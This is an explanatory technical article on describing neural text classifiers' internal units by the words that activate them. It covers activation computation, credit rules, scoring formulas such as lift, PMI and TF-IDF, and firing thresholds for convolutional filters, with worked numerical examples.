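# Explaining neural text classifiers by the words that activate their internal units

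## How a text classifier turns words into activations, and what a global explanation is

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of classes, such as product reviews into positive and negative or forum posts by topic. A neural text classifier learns to do this from labelled examples by adjusting thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which people can't interpret by looking at them. To find out what the classifier has learned, researchers can run a large collection of documents (a corpus) through it, record which words make each internal component respond, and summarize the results as a word list or word cloud for each component.

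A unit is one such component that outputs a single number, called its activation, for a given word, word sequence or document. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that units are also called "neurons", "features" and "experts" in the literature.

### From a review to a vector of activations

A neural classifier processes text in two stages, which *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) separates explicitly. The first stage extracts features by turning a text, such as the made-up headphone review "still working perfect after two years", into a vector **f**, in which each entry is the activation of one unit. The second stage is the output layer, which computes softmax(W**f** + **b**) to get a probability for each class.

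Feature extraction starts by replacing every word with its embedding, a vector of perhaps 50 or 300 numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts start with similar embeddings, even though a classifier may need to tell them apart. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) found that "good" was the nearest neighbour of "bad" in embeddings pre-trained on Google News. After further training on the sentiment of film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "terrible".

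The architectures differ from here. In a convolutional network, a filter is a block of weights a few words wide. It slides along the review, multiplies the embeddings in each window by its weights and adds up the result. The headphone review has four three-word windows, from "still working perfect" to "after two years". Max-pooling keeps only the highest of the four scores, and a rectifier (ReLU) replaces it with zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's activation for the whole review. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained such a network on reviews of electronics. The top three-word sequence for one of its filters was "still working perfect", which scored 6.42, with 1.58 from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect". If no other window in the headphone review scores higher, the unit's activation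 is 6.42, and the last three words do not affect it. The number of units does not depend on the length of the text. In the worked example in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), nine filters reduce an 11-token sentence to nine numbers, and they would also reduce a whole page to nine numbers.

A recurrent network takes the words in order and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the basic update, which in slightly different letters is

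$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(A\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + B\,\mathbf{x}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the embedding of word $t$ and $A$ and $B$ hold learned weights. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, which are learned multipliers that regulate how much of the old memory survives each step and how much of the new word enters. Each dimension of the hidden state is a unit. Its activation after "years" depends on the whole preceding text, and it can be negative as well as positive. It need not correspond to any word at all: Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found LSTM cells that keep track of line length, or of whether a quotation or bracket is still open. Many classifiers run a second LSTM from the end of the text backwards, so that between them the units cover both directions.

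Each unit in a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below, plus a constant, and with ReLU it outputs zero whenever the result is negative. The unit depends on one word if the layer below is a single word's embedding, and on the whole document if the layer below is a summary of the document. *BAS* (2019), a system for choosing answers to questions, has a dense layer of 1,024 ReLU units between a 768-number summary of the text and a two-way output.

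That summary came from a transformer, which updates all positions in the text at once. In each layer, every word's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at the other positions, with weights that the network computes from the words themselves, and then passes through a small dense network. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) places a special classification token in front of every text. After the last layer, the 768 numbers at that position (in the smaller version) serve as **f**, and each of them can depend on any word in the review. The original code also applies a tanh before the output layer, which keeps the activations between −1 and 1 (*MaxPoolBERT*, 2025). In GPT-style transformers, each position draws only on the text to its left, so classifiers built on them use the vector of the last token instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes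 both arrangements and still treats the BERT type as a standard production classifier, with running times of 5 to 50 milliseconds.

How much text a unit draws on affects how easily a researcher can describe it in words. A pooled filter's activation can be traced to one window of text, but an LSTM or transformer unit's activation depends on the whole text, so the researcher needs a rule for attributing it to particular words.

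### Class weights, ablation and relevance scores

The output layer gives every class $k$ a score, $\sum_j W_{kj} f_j + b_k$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The class weight $W_{kj}$ determines how much the activation of unit $j$ raises or lowers the score of class $k$. In one of the restaurant-review classifiers that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained, a unit had a class weight of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative. The "still working perfect" unit belongs to a different model, but if it had these weights, an activation of 6.42 would add 0.88 to the positive score and subtract 0.87 from the negative one. If the other contributions to the two scores were equal, the classifier would give the positive class a probability of about 85%.

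This simple reading works only for the last layer of units before the output. Jacovi and colleagues note that when more nonlinear layers follow a unit, it is much harder to tell which class the unit supports.

A classifier may not need a unit with a large class weight, since other units may carry the same information. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means switching the unit off, usually by fixing its output at zero, and measuring how the classifier's performance changes. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did so by zeroing the unit's column in W. They trained networks of 30 units on only 500 reviews, and crowd workers rated how well each unit's word cloud fitted the class it supported. Switching off the ten best-rated units lowered the F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) from 0.732 to 0.676. Switching off the ten worst-rated units raised it to 0.743,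 but results varied by about 0.04 between training runs, so that rise may well be noise. The researchers retrained the output layer after each removal, so the drop in F1 measures only what the remaining units could not replace.

A relevance score goes back from a unit, or from the output, to the words. It is a number for how much one input word contributed. For the text "great food" and the class positive, to borrow an example from Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, an explanation method might give "great" a higher score than "food". The crudest way to get such a number is to delete the word and see how far the class score falls. Gradient methods ask instead how sensitive the score is to small changes in the word's embedding. Layer-wise relevance propagation hands the activation back through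 the network one layer at a time. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, each input $j$ below it receives

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

where $z_{jk}$ is what $j$ contributed to $k$ on the way forward, that is, its own value times the connecting weight, plus an equal share of the constant.

For the headphone review and the convolutional filter, this procedure returns the numbers given earlier, ignoring the constant. "Perfect" receives 3.62 of the 6.42, a little over half, and "after", "two" and "years" receive nothing. An LSTM's activation can't be divided as cleanly, because its gates multiply the signal they regulate. A common version of the method gives the gates no relevance by convention. Poerner and colleagues call all such methods approximations with their own sources of error, though layer-wise relevance propagation was among the most reliable in their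 comparison.

### Local and global explanations

A relevance score applies to one word in one text, so on its own it gives a local explanation, which explains a single prediction. In one of Poerner and colleagues' examples, a network assigned a post to an electronics newsgroup, and relevance propagation marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence, though the human annotator had not. The network had probably learned the name as a cue, because 11 of its 13 appearances in the corpus are in electronics posts. This one case is not enough to tell whether the classifier relies on names in general.

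A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole corpus. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the same collection of newsgroup posts to build word clouds for the units of classifiers that separate atheist from Christian posts, and found Keith, Gregg and Schneider among the prominent words for atheism. The word clouds reveal this reliance on names without anyone having to find a post that shows it.

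Researchers can build a global explanation out of words in two ways. They can start from the output, add up each word's relevance for a class over all documents, and get one word ranking per class. Or they can start from a hidden unit and get one word list per unit. The class ranking is shorter and shows which words support the "positive" class, but it loses the grouping of words by unit. In the electronics model of Jacovi and colleagues, "still working perfect" and "deserves four stars" topped the lists of different filters. A ranking for the positive class would presumably mix "perfect" and "stars", and a reader could not tell that the network separates durability from star ratings.

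If people could tell from the word lists what each entry of **f** stood for, they could also read the output layer as a weighted vote. For example, they could see that the durability unit is strongly active and how much it counts for positive, and that the complaint unit is inactive. They could then spot errors. Another unit in the restaurant classifiers had a class weight of 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative. It raised both scores, but softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the unit counted as evidence for negative. Some people who saw its word cloud thought it conveyed positive sentiment. A ranking per class could not have revealed this mismatch, because it does not show a unit's words alongside its weights.

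This kind of explanation depends on each unit having one clear meaning. Jacovi and colleagues found that a single filter often responds to several quite different families of phrases, which makes its effect on the prediction hard to interpret. The number of units also matters. A person can read 30 word clouds in an afternoon, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues doubted that people could reasonably do the same for the 768 units of BERT, and suggested switching off larger components instead.

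### From optimised images to counted words

The practice of describing a unit by whatever activates it most has its roots in computer vision. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called their technique activation maximisation. They kept the trained parameters fixed and searched for the image

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{x}\|=\rho} h(\mathbf{x}),$$

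where $h(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's activation and the fixed length $\rho$ prevents the search from succeeding just by making every pixel more intense. The search begins with random pixels and moves them, step by step, in the direction that raises the activation. On handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes, most of nine random starts ended in roughly the same pattern, so one picture could reasonably stand for the unit.

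They had first considered the simpler method of finding the images in the dataset that activate the unit most. They objected that this leaves open how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image caused the activation.

For text, unlike images, searching the data for inputs that activate a unit works better than constructing an artificial input. Constructing an input requires changing it by small amounts, which is impossible with words. Researchers can change embeddings instead, but Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. Ming and colleagues gave up on the image methods for this reason and explained recurrent units by the words that change their activations. The objections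 to searching the data are also much weaker for text. "Perfect" appears in exactly the same form in thousands of reviews, while patches of pixels hardly ever repeat exactly, so a researcher can combine the inputs that activate a unit by counting them. Pooling or relevance scores can indicate which words in a document were responsible. Only the choice of how many inputs to keep, or how strong an activation must be to count, remains as difficult as it is for images.

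Counting is limited by the corpus, which contains only what people happened to write. *Feature Visualization*, an article on the Distill site, argues that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Poerner and colleagues did something similar for text, with a search that starts from soft mixtures of words and gradually forces them towards single words. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the best five-word sequence in the corpus was about horses and reached an activation of 9.45. The optimised sequence combined horses with motorcycles, which were missing from the corpus result, and reached 13.32.

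Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) found a far wider gap in BERT. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, they tested 924 units and found that the most activating real word produced an activation of 1.28 on average, against 42.5 for an optimised input. They concluded that single words cannot represent what a unit encodes. This is a serious warning about BERT's units, but the 3% ratio overstates its relevance to explaining a classifier. They gave the model one word at a time and had not trained it to classify anything. More importantly, the optimised inputs resemble no word in the vocabulary, so no document could contain them. A global explanation of a classifier has to describe what its units respond to in real reviews, and a word list may do that fairly well even if it is a poor guide to everything the units could respond to.

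## How the table of units and words is built

A unit-word table has a row for each unit and a column for each word, and each cell records how often or how strongly the word activates the unit. The highest-scoring words in a row make up the unit's word list. The researcher has to make several choices in this process, and they can produce quite different lists for the same unit.

### The steps

1. Choose a layer of the trained classifier and a corpus to run through it.
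2. Record each unit's activation, either at every word or once per document.
3. Set a firing threshold, which is the activation above which a unit counts as responding.
4. Apply a credit rule, which determines which unit and which word each activation counts for.
5. Add up or average the credits in each cell of the table.
6. Normalise the results, so that common words and very active units do not dominate.
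7. Rank the words in each row and display the top ones as a list or a word cloud.

For a classifier, the obvious layer to use is the last one before the output, because a reader can compare each unit's words with its class weights. The corpus is usually the classifier's own training or test set.

Units with a rectifier have a natural firing threshold of zero. For other units the researcher has to pick one. A common option is a percentile of the activations, as Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. If the 95th percentile is computed separately for each unit, every unit fires on 5% of words, including units that hardly react to anything. With a single threshold for all units, those with large outputs fire constantly and those with small outputs never do. Baeumel and colleagues put BERT's units on one scale by dividing each activation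 by the unit's maximum, though one extreme activation can then make all of that unit's other activations look small. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, avoided thresholds when they tested descriptions of units in a medical search system. They counted a unit as active on a text if it was among the 20 strongest for that text.

Sajjad and colleagues call these techniques corpus-based methods. Some start from a unit and look for what it responds to, which means reading along a row of the table. Others start from a concept, such as the names of countries, and look for the units that respond to it, which means reading down the columns for those names. In an early example of the first approach, Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word contexts that activated each unit most and named the common pattern by hand. Na and colleagues automated the naming. They used a parser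 to split the sentences that activated each unit most into phrases, built artificial sentences that highlight one phrase, for example by repeating it, and checked which units reacted. Sajjad and colleagues warn that a unit may then be reacting to the repetition. They add that corpus-based methods treat units one at a time, so they miss concepts that several units encode together.

### Which unit and which word get the credit

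Suppose a review reads "the kettle leaked and I want a refund", and a unit outputs 0.9 at "refund", 0.3 at "leaked" and zero at the other six words.

The simplest credit rule counts every unit above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, this unit gets one credit for "refund" and one for "leaked". *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) applied the rule to rectified units in OPT, a family of language models, and added a strict test for whether a unit detects particular words. The unit has to fire on at least 95% of a word's occurrences, which rules out units that react to the word only in some contexts. The few words that meet this condition also have to account for at least 95% of all the unit's firings, which rules out units that react to many other things as well.

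This rule ignores the strength of an activation, so 0.3 counts as much as 0.9. It also credits the current word with activation caused by earlier words. If "not" switches on an LSTM unit that stays on through "worth the money", the rule also credits "worth", "the" and "money". Ming and colleagues avoid this by recording a word's expected response, the average change in a unit's activation when the word arrives. Special tokens also cause problems, and Voita and colleagues had to leave out the token that marks the beginning of a text because it accounted for most of the activations of many units.

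*TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2019) uses a stricter rule that credits each word only to its most active unit. If one unit outputs 0.9 at "refund" and another outputs 1.1, the rule credits the word only to the second. Each word then appears under few units, which makes the lists easier to tell apart, but a unit that is never the most active has an empty row, however often it fires.

In a convolutional network, max-pooling already selects one window per filter, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues credit that window. For a filter three words wide, it might be "want a refund". This leaves out any other window in the review that scored nearly as high. It also credits the whole n-gram (a sequence of consecutive words), although "want" and "a" may have contributed nothing. Poerner and colleagues found signs of this in a model that maps text to visual features. The corpus n-grams that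 most strongly activated its units contained function words, but the inputs they optimised for the same units rarely did, which suggests that the model ignores such words.

Some units, such as those at BERT's classification token, have only one activation per document. For these, the researcher can credit every word in the documents that activate the unit strongly, including "kettle" and "the" in the example. In *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024) did this with topics instead of words. For each unit, they collected the 1% of Amazon reviews that activated it most (435 reviews), and a language model tagged each review with topics such as "Battery" or "Smell". They had to drop the topics "Positive", "Product Quality" and "User Experience" because these fitted more than 80% of the units. Common words cause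 the same problem in a word list. For ten units, the topics from two separate halves of the corpus had an overlap of 0.95 out of 1 at the best setting. This rules out sampling flukes, but a topic that merely occurs alongside whatever activates the unit would also appear in both halves.

Bouchacourt and Brison's results show how well this crude rule can work. Their units come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as many features with only a few active at once. For each unit, they took the five passages and five search queries that activated it most and picked out the words that were unusually frequent in them. One unit got "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised", where "recognised" presumably happened to be in one of the ten texts. They then gave a language model only the word list and asked how likely the unit was to fire on new texts.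 Its answers correlated at 0.439 with what the unit did. A description written by a language model did no better (0.440), and showing the raw texts did worse (0.308). However, sparse-autoencoder features were easier to describe than the original embeddings in all their comparisons, so word lists for a classifier's ordinary units would probably predict activations less well.

The last rule uses relevance scores to divide an activation among the words, so that "refund" might get 0.7 of the 0.9 and "want" 0.1. In principle this rule loses the least information, since it can credit earlier words and ignore irrelevant ones. But errors in the relevance method carry over to the list, and researchers often simplify the scores before using them. For their LSTM units, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues kept the three most relevant words from each text, which records three words even when none of them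 matters much. The resulting word clouds were a poor guide to which units mattered on restaurant reviews. Switching off the ten units whose clouds people rated best lowered the F1 score by only 0.001, while switching off the middle ten lowered it by 0.014.

### The scoring formulas

Once the credits are in place, the researcher needs a score for each cell. Suppose the corpus contains $N$ word occurrences, of which $n_w$ are the word $w$. Unit $j$ fires $K_j$ times in total and $k_{jw}$ times on $w$. If $a_j(i)$ is its activation at occurrence $i$, and $w_i$ is the word there, the basic scores are

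$$\text{raw count} = k_{jw}, \qquad \text{mean activation} = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i:\,w_i = w} a_j(i),$$

$$\text{firing rate} = \frac{k_{jw}}{n_w}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{k_{jw}/n_w}{K_j/N}.$$

The denominator of the lift, $K_j/N$, is the unit's base rate, which is how often it fires across all words. A lift of 10 means the unit fires ten times as often on this word as on words in general.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word and the firing coincide with how often they would coincide by chance:

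$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{k_{jw}/N}{(K_j/N)(n_w/N)}.$$

PMI is the logarithm of the lift. The base rate is the same for every word in a row of the table, so firing rate, lift and PMI rank a unit's words in the same order. Lift and PMI help only when comparing units, because a firing rate of 0.5 is much more remarkable for a unit with a base rate of 0.05 than for one with a base rate of 0.4.

TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) comes from search engines, which use it to find words that are frequent in one document and rare in others. If each unit plays the part of a document, the score is

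$$\text{TF-IDF} = \frac{k_{jw}}{K_j}\,\log\frac{U}{u_w},$$

where $U$ is the number of units and $u_w$ is how many of them fire on $w$ at least once. A word that activates every unit scores zero. This can be too harsh in a large corpus, where nearly every unit fires on "not" sooner or later and the word disappears from all the lists.

Bouchacourt and Brison instead computed the second factor from actual documents, which reduces the weight of words that are common in the corpus. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* that a word can still score highly in several groups of documents where it is equally common, as long as it is missing from a fair share of the corpus. In restaurant reviews, "ordered" might well appear in the list of every unit. Horn and colleagues therefore compare a word's rate in one group with its typical rate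 in the others, averaging the difference between the two rates and a capped ratio of them. The ratio picks up words that are uncommon everywhere but much more common in this group. If two words each appear in 5% of documents elsewhere, but one appears in 30% of the group's documents and the other in all of them, the ratio can't separate them because both reach the cap. The difference ranks the word that appears in all of the group's documents higher.

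The denominator of the average also affects how highly frequent words score. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025) defines a unit's mean response to a word, then rescales these means to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. But the printed formula divides by the corpus size $N$ instead of the word's own count $n_w$. Since $N$ is the same for all words, it cancels out in the rescaling, leaving each word's share of the unit's total activation. Frequent words therefore get a large share even if the unit responds to them weakly.

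### A worked example

Suppose a unit fires on 50 of 1,000 word occurrences, a base rate of 0.05. It fires on 10 of the 20 occurrences of "not", 8 of the 10 occurrences of "refund", 6 of the 60 occurrences of "the" and the only occurrence of "landfill". The remaining 25 firings are spread over other words.

| Word | Firings / occurrences | Firing rate | Lift | Smoothed firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
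| not | 10 / 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.275 |
| refund | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.300 |
| the | 6 / 60 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.088 |
| landfill | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.095 |

By raw count the order is not, refund, the, landfill. By firing rate it is landfill, refund, not, the.

"Landfill" ranks first based on a single occurrence, which is very little evidence. Even if the unit fired at random, it would have a 5% chance of firing on each word. If 200 of the 1,000 occurrences were words that appear only once, about ten of those words would reach a firing rate of 1 by chance and fill the top of the list.

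Smoothing corrects for this by adding imaginary occurrences of every word. In the last column, each word gets 20 extra occurrences at the base rate, so the unit fires on one of them and the score becomes $(k+1)/(n+20)$. "Landfill" drops from 1/1 to 2/21 (0.095), and "refund" from 8/10 to 9/30 (0.30). The order is now "refund", "not", "landfill", "the".

The ranking depends on the choice of 20 imaginary occurrences. With 30, "the" would overtake "landfill". With 40, "refund" and "not" would tie at 0.20, and with more than 40, "not" would rank first. As the number grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by excess count, which is how many more times the unit fires on a word than expected from the base rate (9 for "not", 7.5 for "refund", 3 for "the" and 0.95 for "landfill").

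TF-IDF also depends on how many units fire on each word. If 15 of the classifier's 30 units fire on "not", 3 on "refund", all 30 on "the" and only this one on "landfill", the scores are 0.37 for "refund", 0.14 for "not", 0.07 for "landfill" and 0 for "the".

The ranking of words depends on the scoring formula as well as on the unit. For the same unit, the top word is "not", "landfill" or "refund" depending on the formula, so a reader who saw only the top of the list might conclude that the unit detects negation, waste or complaints about money.

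The choice of formula makes a difference in real models too. Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking units for a given concept, including two that use only corpus statistics. One is the mean activation on the concept's words minus the mean on all other words. The other is an overlap score, which for a single word comes to

$$\frac{k_{jw}}{n_w + K_j - k_{jw}},$$

that is, the occurrences where the word and the firing coincide, divided by those where there is at least one of the two. In the example it gives 0.17 for "not", 0.15 for "refund", 0.06 for "the" and 0.02 for "landfill". For parts of speech in BERT, Fan and colleagues measured how far each method's top units agreed with those of the other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The difference in means reached 0.27 and the overlap score 0.16. A random selection got 0.02, so the methods were finding some of the same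 units, but most of each list depended on the method.

### Frequent words and rare words

The worked example is artificial, but Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found both problems with real reviews. They ranked words for each class of a classifier, not for each unit, using the word occurrences that an explanation method called Anchor had marked as decisive. An occurrence is decisive if the prediction usually stays the same when the other words change at random. The same arithmetic applies to units if the occurrences Anchor marked are replaced by those on which a unit fired.

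For toy reviews that the classifier judged not to be spam, a score based on the total number of marks ranked "not", "but", "it", "the" and "disappointment" highest, followed by "to" and "this". Dividing by the number of times each word occurred gave "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths". Neither list helps much in understanding what the classifier has learned.

Their own score assumes that some of the marks are mistakes. At the setting they used, it is twice the word's share of all marked occurrences minus its share of all unmarked ones, followed by smoothing that does not affect the order. This score changed the top of the list to "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke", "small". In the worked example it would still rank "the" above "landfill", because "the" makes up 12% of the marked occurrences and only 6% of the unmarked ones. "The" would fall to the bottom only if it were much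 more common among the unmarked occurrences.

Mor and colleagues tested the lists by deleting the top words from the reviews and measuring how far the probability of the class fell. Averaging did clearly worse than the other scores, which is strong evidence against using unsmoothed rates. The total and the new score performed about equally well, so the argument for the new score depends mostly on its lists being more informative to read, which the deletion test can't measure.

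Smoothing is also useful for ratios. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) divides how often a feature fires on texts that contain reasoning by how often it fires on texts that do not, after adding 0.01 to both frequencies. A feature that fires on 1% of the texts with reasoning and none of the others gets a ratio of 2 instead of infinity.

A cruder way to handle rare words is to drop them. Mor and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than five times, which sped up computation with little loss of quality. But a unit may specialise in uncommon words. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features from the first layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. Of the features that encode a single token, 28% encode one outside the 10,000 most frequent. The figure for polysemantic features, which respond to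 several unrelated patterns, is 53%. In a corpus of a few hundred reviews, most such tokens would fall below a cutoff of five, so a word list could not show what these features respond to.

Some researchers describe a unit without a corpus, by comparing its learned vector with the model's word embeddings. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this method can also go wrong for frequent words, because their embeddings are often unusually long. The survey describes one proposed correction that uses mutual information, the average of PMI over all outcomes.

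### Stop words, word fragments and negative activations

Many programs remove stop words such as "the", "and" and "of" before they rank anything. This makes the rankings more readable, but standard stop-word lists often include "not". Without stop words, Mor and colleagues' list for the toy reviews lost its top two words, "not" and "but", and began with "small", "broke" and "disappointed". The two lost words may be among the most important for a sentiment classifier. Function words can matter elsewhere too. Poerner and colleagues found that the best inputs for some units in a language model included them in grammatical positions, such as "under an" before "umbrella". Scoring all words and hiding stop words only in the display is safer, because a reader can bring them back.

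Transformers split text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words, and treat "refund", "Refund" and "refunds" as different tokens. Voita and colleagues found that when a unit in OPT detects a group of tokens, these are mostly variants of one word. One unit responded to "school" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, and also to "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". If each variant has its own column, the evidence for the word is divided among them. For example, if the ten occurrences of "refund" in the worked example were six of "refund", with five firings, and four of "Refund", with three, the smoothed scores would be 0.23 and 0.17, both below the 0.275 of "not". Adding up the variants' counts before scoring restores "refund" to first place. Words that the model splits into several fragments need another rule, such as using the activation at the last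 fragment, when the model has processed the whole word.

All the formulas so far assume that a unit either fires or does not. For a tanh unit, a strongly negative activation carries as much information as a strongly positive one. For example, if the unit's weight for the class "positive" is negative, an activation of −0.9 raises that class's score. A tanh unit therefore needs two thresholds and two word lists, one for each end of the scale, because a single list of the highest activations would leave out the words with strongly negative ones. A single average can hide even more, because a word that produces 0.8 in some contexts and −0.8 in others can average to zero and look irrelevant. Rescaling a row to sum to 1 also makes no sense here, since the positive and negative entries may nearly cancel.

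Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues made two word clouds for each of their LSTM units, one of words with positive relevance and one of words with negative relevance. This differs slightly from splitting words by the sign of the unit's activation. A word can have negative relevance in a text where the activation is positive, if it lowered an activation that other words had raised.

### Display and cost

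A word cloud shows scores as font sizes, which readers can compare only within one cloud. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, a 2021 paper, cautions that two words of the same size in different clouds may have different scores. The words for a unit that barely responds to anything can therefore appear as large as those for a very selective unit. A plain list with the firings and occurrences beside each word takes no more space, and it would show that the score for "landfill" is based on a single case.

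Counting takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass per document and no training. Voita and colleagues analysed models with up to 66 billion parameters on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time. They used over 5 million tokens for most of their results and over 20 million for the rest.

Storage can be more of a problem. Mondal and colleagues recorded 9,216 activations for each of 86,948 reviews, or about 801 million numbers, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Recording activations for every word separately would have multiplied that by the length of the reviews, which ranged from 10 to 200 words. For most scores, the researcher can avoid this by keeping only running totals for each cell. A table of 9,216 units and 30,000 tokens has 276 million cells, many of which would probably stay empty, and its size does not grow with the corpus. However,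 the researcher then has to run the whole corpus again to try a new threshold or credit rule.

Relevance scores take much more computation, because they generally require a backward pass for every combination of unit and document. For 30 units and 500 reviews that is 15,000 passes, which is manageable, but Mondal and colleagues' units and reviews would require 801 million. Methods that repeatedly alter the text are slower still. Mor and colleagues report that the public version of Anchor took almost two days on 10,000 documents. Improvements to the code cut this to a little over an hour, and their further shortcuts made it up to 30 times faster. All of these times are for explaining only the classifier's output, not its hidden units.

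## Convolutional filters and the word sequences they select

Convolutional networks with max-pooling are the easiest classifiers to describe in words, because each filter's activation for a document comes from a single n-gram.

Suppose filter $j$ is $\ell$ words wide. Let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be the embeddings of the $\ell$ words starting at word $i$, joined end to end into one long vector, and let $\mathbf{f}_j$ be the filter's weights, a vector of the same length. In the network of Jacovi and colleagues, the filter's score for that n-gram and its activation for the whole document are

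$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle, \qquad p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right),$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To find the n-gram behind an activation, the researcher only has to note which $i$ gave the maximum.

The score also splits exactly into one term per word. The filter's weights consist of $\ell$ blocks $\mathbf{f}_j^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{f}_j^{(\ell)}$, each as long as one embedding, so

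$$\langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle = \sum_{s=1}^{\ell} \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+s-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(s)} \rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{i+s-1}$ is the embedding of the word at position $s$ of the n-gram. Each term is a position score. For "still working perfect", these are the 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 given earlier. If the filter also adds a constant, it is the same for every n-gram and does not affect which one wins.

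Both results depend on the network pooling over the whole text directly after its first convolutional layer. If a second convolutional layer comes before the pooling, each value depends on a wider stretch of text and no longer splits into separate terms for each word.

Jacovi and colleagues trained classifiers of this type on three sets of reviews, each split evenly between positive and negative. One had about 10,000 short extracts from film reviews, one had 200,000 electronics reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and one had 560,000 Yelp reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. The embeddings had 50 dimensions, and the filters were two, three or four words wide.

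### Informative and accidental n-grams

Max-pooling returns the highest-scoring n-gram even if nothing in the text matches the filter. Jacovi and colleagues illustrated this by training a network with ten filters on the electronics reviews. Six of the filters supported the negative class. One positive review contained the words "fits perfectly" after a word outside the network's vocabulary. A positive filter selected this three-word sequence with a score of 4.12. A negative filter also selected it, with a score of only 0.92, because nothing else in the review scored higher on that filter. A unit-word table that counted every selected n-gram would list "perfectly" under a negative filter.

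They call such n-grams accidental, as opposed to deliberate n-grams, which the filter selects because they score highly. To separate the two, they looked for a firing threshold for each filter. They first assigned each filter to the class for which it has the largest class weight. Then they ran the classifier over a set of texts and recorded the filter's activation for each text and whether the classifier predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is

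$$\text{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\text{texts with } p_j \ge t \text{ and the filter's class predicted}}{\text{texts with } p_j \ge t}.$$

Each filter's threshold is the lowest activation value that reaches a chosen purity, and 0.75 was found to work well. Suppose a positive filter has an activation of at least 1 on 800 of 1,000 reviews, and the classifier calls 480 of those 800 positive. The purity at 1 is then 0.60, which is too low. If the activation is at least 2.5 on 400 reviews and the classifier calls 300 of them positive, the purity at 2.5 is 0.75. If no lower value reaches 0.75, the threshold is 2.5, and the n-grams the filter selects in the other 600 reviews count as accidental.

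To test whether the activations below the thresholds matter, they set them all to zero and measured the classifier's accuracy again. At a purity of 0.75, this removed about 44% of the pooled values on the film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. The electronics reviews gave similar results. One filter in the film-review network lost 99.99% of its values, which practically switched it off, but accuracy did not fall.

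Without a threshold, up to 44% of the credits in a table for this network would go to n-grams that the classifier doesn't need. A threshold of zero would be too low, since it would let through the score of 0.92 for "fits perfectly", and in some networks it would exclude nothing. For example, the network in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) passes every score through a sigmoid, which converts it to a number between 0 and 1. All the pooled values are therefore above zero, and every filter would get a credit in every document.

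Jacovi and colleagues recommend choosing the purity level separately for each model and dataset, rather than always using 0.75. Purity compares a filter with the prediction of the whole network, and they note that each filter agrees less with that prediction when there are more filters. Reaching the same purity then requires higher thresholds, which discard more n-grams.

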